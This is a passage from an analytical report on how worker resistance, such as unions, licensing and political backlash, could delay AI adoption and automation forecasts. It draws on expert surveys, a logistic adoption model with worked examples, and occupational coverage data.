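More recent surveys use different questions, so they can't show whether the gap has closed. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly, asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median computer scientist gave it a 15% chance, and the median AI industry or policy expert 23%. "Most tasks" is a lower bar than "every task", and the panel did not ask when all occupations could be automated.

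### What economists expect from very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most studies in separating AI's capabilities from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each.

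In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. This rules out high cost and poor quality, two of the usual explanations for slow adoption.

The table gives median answers, with the two groups of AI professionals combined. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62% in early 2026.

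| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth to 2030, if rapid | Annual growth in 2045–49, if rapid | Participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI industry and policy | 15% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 55% |
| General public | 19% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 58% |

Economists expected AI that beats people at most tasks to raise annual growth in the American economy by about one percentage point, from a recent rate of about 2.4%. They also expected labour force participation to fall to about 59% by 2050 even with slow AI progress, because the population is ageing. They expected a larger fall with rapid progress, and Karger and colleagues attribute the difference, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

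Economists who expected capable AI to produce only modest growth most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. Karger and colleagues had reminded respondents that "regulation, social norms, or integration challenges" could delay deployment, so the forecasts include resistance from workers implicitly. Social norms might include illustrators' hostility to AI, but they also include patients' preference for human doctors, and nobody asked respondents how much either mattered.

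The survey also included a forecast of the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Karger and colleagues started from an estimate of 3.35% for 2024. Economists expected this to reach 8% in 2030 under slow progress and 24% under rapid progress. For 2050, they expected 25% and 62%. Under rapid progress, then, they expected people to spend more than three-quarters of their working hours in 2030 not using AI that was better than them at most of their work.

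That measure could understate AI's role because it excludes hours of work that AI takes over entirely. If AI replaced 40 of 100 workers and helped 15 of the other 60, it would assist only 25% of the remaining hours. But economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 under rapid AI progress, so they can't have expected replacement on that scale and must have expected slow deployment.

Economists disagreed more about the economy than about AI. Karger and colleagues found that differences in how likely economists thought each scenario was accounted for 0.3% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, while differences in what they expected within a scenario accounted for 16.1%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that people mainly disagreed about the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge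 that some of the 16.1% may come from economists picturing the same scenario differently, but that is unlikely to reverse the result.

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a shorter version of the survey to a different group of economists. Their median estimate of the chance of rapid progress was 20%, twice the earlier figure, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%.

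These forecasts may reflect less careful thought about diffusion than they appear to. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stayed too close to it. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The survey also ended before AI's advances in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, which persuaded Patel to move his own dates earlier.

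Any allowance for resistance from workers should show up most clearly in forecasts for particular occupations. Economists thought health professionals and personal care workers were among the most likely to gain jobs by 2030, and keyboard clerks among the most likely to lose them. Health professionals have licences and most clerks don't, but care also has to be given in person, and an ageing population needs more of it. Assuming rapid AI progress made no statistically distinguishable difference to the ranking. These answers don't separate the protection workers win for themselves from the protection that comes with the nature of their work.

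### A model in which nobody objects

Economic models of AI have to state their assumptions, so their omissions are easier to see. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models a feedback loop. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", the computing power available to AI after adjusting for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks and supplies more digital workers to do them. This raises output, part of which goes back into AI investment.

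In the model, a single planner chooses investments to maximise consumption over time. The planner's constraints include energy limits and the cost of expanding factories and data centres quickly. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, which tends to reduce investment. The model offers two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over: either all of them move smoothly to other tasks, or all of them leave the labour force for good.

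The model leaves out resistance from workers. Nobody in it can refuse to use AI, vote for a strike or lobby for licensing requirements, and a planner who cares only about total consumption has no reason to leave capable AI idle. Users could slow everything down by raising the cost of building capital, but that would delay data centres for the whole economy. To represent a contract that keeps AI out of one occupation, the model would need a set of tasks that AI can do but isn't allowed to.

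Tasks that licences and contracts reserve for people could matter a lot if they are bottlenecks. In an extreme case, every product needs a fixed amount of every task, so more of one can't make up for less of another. If AI does 90% of tasks in unlimited quantity and all the displaced workers move to the other 10%, each remaining task has ten times as many workers, and output can rise at most tenfold. If licences and contracts reserve another 10% of tasks, workers have to cover 20% and the limit falls to fivefold. If displaced workers leave the labour force instead, output doesn't rise in either case.

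Businesses can often find a way around a bottleneck, so the true effect would be smaller, but the calculation shows why protected tasks matter more as automation advances. If people still did half of all tasks, reserving another 10% of tasks for them would lower the limit only from 2 times to about 1.7 times. Leaving out resistance would therefore cause the largest errors in forecasts that expect AI to do nearly everything.

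## How can a forecaster estimate the delay?

To allow for resistance, a forecaster can split the work into a part that workers resist and a part that they don't, give each its own adoption curve, and add the two together. The usual choice is the logistic curve, a formula for the S-curve described at the start:

$$A(t)=\frac{C}{1+e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

Here A(t) is the share of work in which people use the technology in year t. Each kind of resistance changes one of the other three letters:

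- *m* is the midpoint, the year when adoption reaches half its final level. A delay raises m.
- *k* sets how steeply adoption rises. If k is 0.8 and everyone eventually adopts, the ratio of work done with the technology to work done without it multiplies by about 2.2 every year. A slowdown lowers k.
- *C* is the final share. A ceiling lowers C.

The economist Zvi Griliches used this kind of curve in 1957 to study how hybrid corn spread through the American Midwest. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo explain in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) that countries' curves can likewise differ in their midpoint, slope or final level.

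A forecaster who models resistance by lowering k also has to raise m. Lowering k alone tilts the curve around its midpoint, which raises adoption in the early years, and resistance is unlikely to do that. With k = 0.8 and m = 5, adoption passes 10% in year 2.3 and 90% in year 7.7. If the forecaster halves k and raises m to 7.7, adoption still passes 10% in year 2.3 but doesn't reach 90% until year 13.2.

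### What a resistant tenth does to the curve

Suppose that k = 0.8, m = 5 and C = 1, and that workers delay the technology by five years in a tenth of the work and not at all in the rest. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for AI. Total adoption is then

$$A(t)=\frac{0.9}{1+e^{-0.8(t-5)}}+\frac{0.1}{1+e^{-0.8(t-10)}}$$

| Share of all work | Year reached without resistance | Year reached with a resistant tenth | Shift |
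|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3 months |
| 90% | 7.7 | 9.1 | 16 months |
| 95% | 8.7 | 10.5 | 22 months |
| 99% | 10.7 | 13.0 | 27 months |

Resistance in a tenth of the work barely delays the 50% mark because the other nine-tenths can compensate. Adoption there has to reach about 55% instead of 50%, which takes only three more months because the curve is steepest at that point. The 90% mark is delayed much longer because the rest of the work has little room left to compensate. When total adoption reaches 90%, it is 96% in the unresisting part and only 33% in the resistant tenth.

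If the resistant tenth never adopted the technology, the 50% mark would come less than a week later than with the five-year delay, but total adoption would never reach 90%. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the resisters will eventually give in when estimating the date of full automation, but not when estimating the date AI will be used in half of all work.

Larger groups delay adoption more. If a fifth of the work never adopted AI, the 50% mark would come nearly eight months later, and if a third never did, it would come about sixteen months later. These delays would double if k were 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the same amount of resistance causes a longer delay when a technology is spreading slowly for other reasons.

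The logistic curve is only an approximation. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies do not spread logistically when researchers measure both how many people use them and how intensively. The share of work done with AI depends on both. The 99% row is the least reliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve's tail.

### How much of the work is resistant?

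Union contracts and licences are the easiest kinds of resistance to count. The table shows how many American workers in several occupations had each in 2025. The union figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), and the licence figures come from its separate licensing data.

| Occupation group | Represented by a union | Licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 4.4% | 6.4% |
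| Business and financial operations | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Sales | 3.1% | 14.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Legal | 8.5% | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 35.9% | 48.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 13.5% | 71.3% |
| Construction and extraction | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| All occupations | 11.2% | 21.6% |

The delay depends on how far this protection overlaps with the work that AI can do. Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by estimating how many of its tasks language models could affect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) averages several such measures and identifies the first four groups in the table as the most exposed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) puts exposure at 0.74 for computer and mathematical occupations and 0.07 for construction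 and extraction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Construction workers are about four times as likely as computer workers to have a union.

Brookings' *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* calls this a "great mismatch". It names education, a moderately exposed sector with many union members, as the one exception. Lawyers may be another, since most need a licence, though few belong to a union.

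In the four most exposed groups combined, unions represent about 6% of employees and about 12% of workers are licensed, so at most about 18% have either a union contract or a licence. Most of those contracts and licences don't restrict AI. An estate agent, for example, needs a licence to sell houses but can still use a chatbot to write the advertisement. If one in three did restrict it, the resistant share would be about 6%, less than the tenth in the example. The one in three is a guess, which a forecaster should replace by checking the contracts and licensing rules in a given occupation.

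American figures are a poor guide to other countries. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* reports that collective agreements cover about a third of employees across its member countries, and that coverage stays high where unions negotiate with many employers at once, even if few workers are members. But the mismatch exists outside the United States too. WageIndicator's *Netherlands* (2025) reports that collective agreements cover 72.5% of Dutch employees overall, 99% in public administration and only 17.4% in specialist business services.

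A country with strong unions doesn't necessarily license many workers. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compared 44 countries and found the lowest share of licensed workers, about 14%, in Denmark, where more than 60% of employees belong to a union. The share was over 40% in India and South Africa. Many countries at the high end have weak governance, so a licence there may restrict less in practice than it does on paper.

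Licences are the safer of the two inputs for a long forecast. The share of American workers with a licence rose from about 5% in the 1950s to about 22% in 2016 and has stayed there, according to CLEAR's *US: New research shows fewer new professions being licensed*, a news item from an association of licensing regulators. States almost never abolish a licence, but they can loosen its restrictions, as Utah has done for prescriptions. A licence can therefore remain in place while its limits on AI adoption loosen.

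### How long does resistance last?

In the cases with known dates, resistance to earlier technologies lasted from about two years at Tilbury's docks to as many as eleven among New York's typesetters. Five years is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a well-organised trade that actively opposes a tool, but it is probably too long for a typical unionised workplace.

Studies of adoption lags cover many more technologies, but they measure a different delay, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. With a newer set of 31 technologies in 139 countries, Fink and colleagues estimated an average of 41 years, ranging from 117 for mechanised spindles to two for 4G mobile networks. Personal computers took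 14 years and the internet six.

A forecaster would be wrong to use 41 years, or even six, as the delay for AI. Lags have shortened by about 1% for each year later that a technology was invented, and AI needed no new cables or factories to reach most users. Generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. This quick access removes one source of delay, but a forecaster can infer little from it about how long a hospital or an insurer will take to reorganize its work around AI.

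The lags are more useful for judging how much national institutions can matter. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies, taken alone, explained about 58% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained about 28%. After accounting for the technology, country differences explained only about 14 percentage points more. Income, infrastructure and schooling all contribute to those differences, so workers' resistance can account for only part of them. A forecaster should therefore spend more effort on what the technology costs and does than on the country's labour relations. However, countries with similar average lags can still have very different rules for individual occupations.

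Genetically modified crops allow a closer comparison, because farmers in different countries planted similar seeds under different rules. WIPO reports that modified cotton took roughly ten years to reach 80% of cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa, partly because South Africa approved the seeds more quickly. Approval rules account for at most this five-year difference, since the two countries' farms also differ.

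### Can customers go elsewhere?

The forecaster should also ask whether non-union firms at home, new firms or suppliers abroad can sell the same thing. A company can buy translations or software from almost anywhere, but a patient needs a nurse nearby and a ship needs a port with road and rail links.

Suppose that from year 5, when half of the unresisting work uses the technology, the resistant firms in the example lose a fifth of their remaining business every year to firms that use it. The 90% mark is then delayed by about seven months instead of sixteen, because the workers who still refuse the technology do less and less of the work.

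A forecaster should track how much of the work is done with AI, not how many people in the occupation use it. If every translator in a country refused machine translation while their former customers used it for 90% of their texts, adoption would be zero among translators and 90% in translation. The risk of confusing the two grows as firms that have never employed people in the occupation enter the market. For example, a survey of law firms would miss a new company that sells AI-written contracts directly to small businesses.

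### Where the estimate can go wrong

The most common error is probably to count resistance twice. If a forecaster takes k and m from the spread of an earlier technology, the curve already includes any resistance that technology met. A curve fitted to AI adoption since 2022 likewise includes the effects of current stigma, contracts and licences. Expert forecasts may also include resistance, as those in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists do. The forecaster should add only the difference between the resistance they expect and the resistance already included.

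That difference can be negative. Union membership in the United States fell from 20.1% in 1983 to 10.0% in 2025, so a curve based on how offices adopted computers in the 1980s reflects more union influence than AI adoption is likely to face. Licensing, however, has become more common since the 1950s. A forecaster who used a mid-century technology as a guide might subtract some delay for unions and add some for licences.

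Another error is to treat today's stigma as permanent. The competence penalty seems to shrink as colleagues start using AI, so it is better modeled as a delay or slowdown in adoption. Objections based on loyalty to the trade have not faded in the same way, and a forecaster could reasonably assume they will last longer. Neither justifies a ceiling on adoption unless a contract, a law or customers also enforce that limit.

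A forecaster can also easily mistake weak technology for resistance. The best check is to look at people who do the same task but have no reason to resist, such as owners of one-person businesses. If they don't use the tool either, it probably isn't good enough yet, and the forecaster should wait for it to improve before counting any delay.

Delays can also overlap. Suppose AI needs four more years to do a job well and legislators need five to change a licensing rule. The rule adds one year if legislators start now and five if they wait until the AI is ready. Adding the two delays when they overlap would overestimate the time to adoption, and radiology suggests that the longer of the two can be a better estimate.

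A forecaster can make the opposite error of attributing every change in an exposed occupation to AI. Frank and colleagues argue that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared. Falling employment in such a job is therefore weak evidence that employers have overcome their workers' resistance and adopted AI.

Finally, resistance can bring automation forward, so a forecaster can include a negative delay among the possible outcomes. For example, a 60% chance of no effect, a 25% chance of a two-year delay and a 15% chance that automation comes a year early give an average delay of about four months. Without the chance of early automation, the average would be six months. These odds are invented, and for many occupations the evidence is too thin to say whether resistance delays automation or speeds it up on average.

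### AI research

A forecaster should estimate resistance in AI research separately because it affects every other occupation. If workers delayed a tenth of ordinary work by one year, the 50% mark in the example would come about five weeks later. If researchers delayed the arrival of capable AI by one year, the whole curve would shift about a year later.

Little holds AI research back at present. Computer occupations have among the lowest rates of union representation and licensing in the table, and nobody needs a licence to train a model. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's office workers as largely detached from organised labour, although AI is now giving them a reason to unionise. A software engineer and union member told Axios of a "large groundswell" of tech workers organising after layoffs.

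The most important test so far is at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that employees at its London office will soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. The organisers mainly object to military and authoritarian uses of the company's technology, and want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That might redirect some research, but it would not stop anybody from using AI to do research faster.

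Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Researchers with scarce skills have far more leverage than most workers because a company can't easily replace hundreds of them. But a slowdown at one developer would leave its rivals free to continue, much as ships once went to Felixstowe instead of Tilbury. To delay the field by much, researchers would need a norm that held across several companies and countries, or a law. Without either, a forecaster should estimate a delay close to zero from workers in AI research, with a small chance of a larger one.

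### Political backlash

The examples so far treat the resistant share as fixed, but it could grow as AI takes more jobs. Surveys suggest workers would support more resistance. In May, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reported AFL-CIO data in which workers favoured limits on AI in the workplace by wide margins and trusted unions more than either political party on the issue, though the AFL-CIO has an interest in that result. The Economic Policy Institute cites a survey in which 43% of non-union workers, or about 56 million people, would vote to unionise. If they all joined, nearly half of American employees would belong to a union.

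Very little of this has happened yet. The union membership rate was 9.9% in 2024 and 10.0% in 2025, and Congress has made little progress on workplace AI. Many people who would vote for a union never get an election, and people who tell pollsters they want limits on AI may care more about prices when they choose a candidate.

A backlash is better modelled as an event that may or may not happen than as a steady reduction in k. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of lawmakers freezing some large use of AI is 3% a year while few people have lost their jobs, and 10% a year once many have. Over five years, the risk of a freeze would be about 14% in the first case and 41% in the second.

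The timing of a backlash matters as much as its probability. A backlash would probably follow job losses, so it would tend to come after adoption was well under way. In the worked example, a two-year freeze on all new uses starting in year 6 would delay the 90% mark by two years but leave the 50% mark unchanged. Like resistance from a small group of workers, a late backlash would matter most to forecasts of near-complete automation, but it could affect far more of the economy, including firms whose workers have neither a union nor a licence.

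A forecaster should give the backlash its own scenario, because a single number would not show the risk. For example, a 20% chance of a two-year freeze adds about five months to the average date but may not move the median.

### Signs that should change the estimate

Changes in what contracts and laws permit are better evidence for raising or lowering the allowance for resistance than surveys of attitudes are.

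| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Larger allowance | Smaller allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions in exposed work | 4.4% of computer workers and 1.1% of finance workers represented | Coverage doubles within a few years | Coverage stays flat despite layoffs |
| AI clauses | 85 to 90 NewsGuild contracts have them, according to Axios | Unions win bans on uses where AI already works well | New clauses mostly require notice or retraining |
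| Contract renewals in 2030 | Dockworkers', writers' and actors' contracts all expire | Bans survive and spread to other industries | Unions trade bans for pay or job guarantees |
| Licensing | Illinois bars AI therapy; Utah allows some AI prescribing | More states reserve tasks for people | More pilots move from full review to spot checks |
| AI developers | Union vote due at Google DeepMind in London | Staff at several companies win limits on automated research | Contracts cover only ethical objections to particular uses |
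| National politics | Governors have vetoed bills against driverless trucks | Bans become law after large job losses | Lawmakers compensate workers and leave AI alone |
| New firms | Few reliable figures on firms built around AI | They fail to win customers from established firms | They grow quickly in occupations that resist |

A forecaster should use each sign to adjust the curve parameter it affects: m for a notice period, k for a pay clause, and C for a ban until the contract expires.

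A forecaster would learn the most by tracking the gap in AI use between similar workplaces that have the same tools but different degrees of worker control. If the gap closed as the tools improved, the forecaster should treat resistance as a delay. If it stayed open for years while customers remained with the resisting firms, a lasting limit on adoption would become more plausible.
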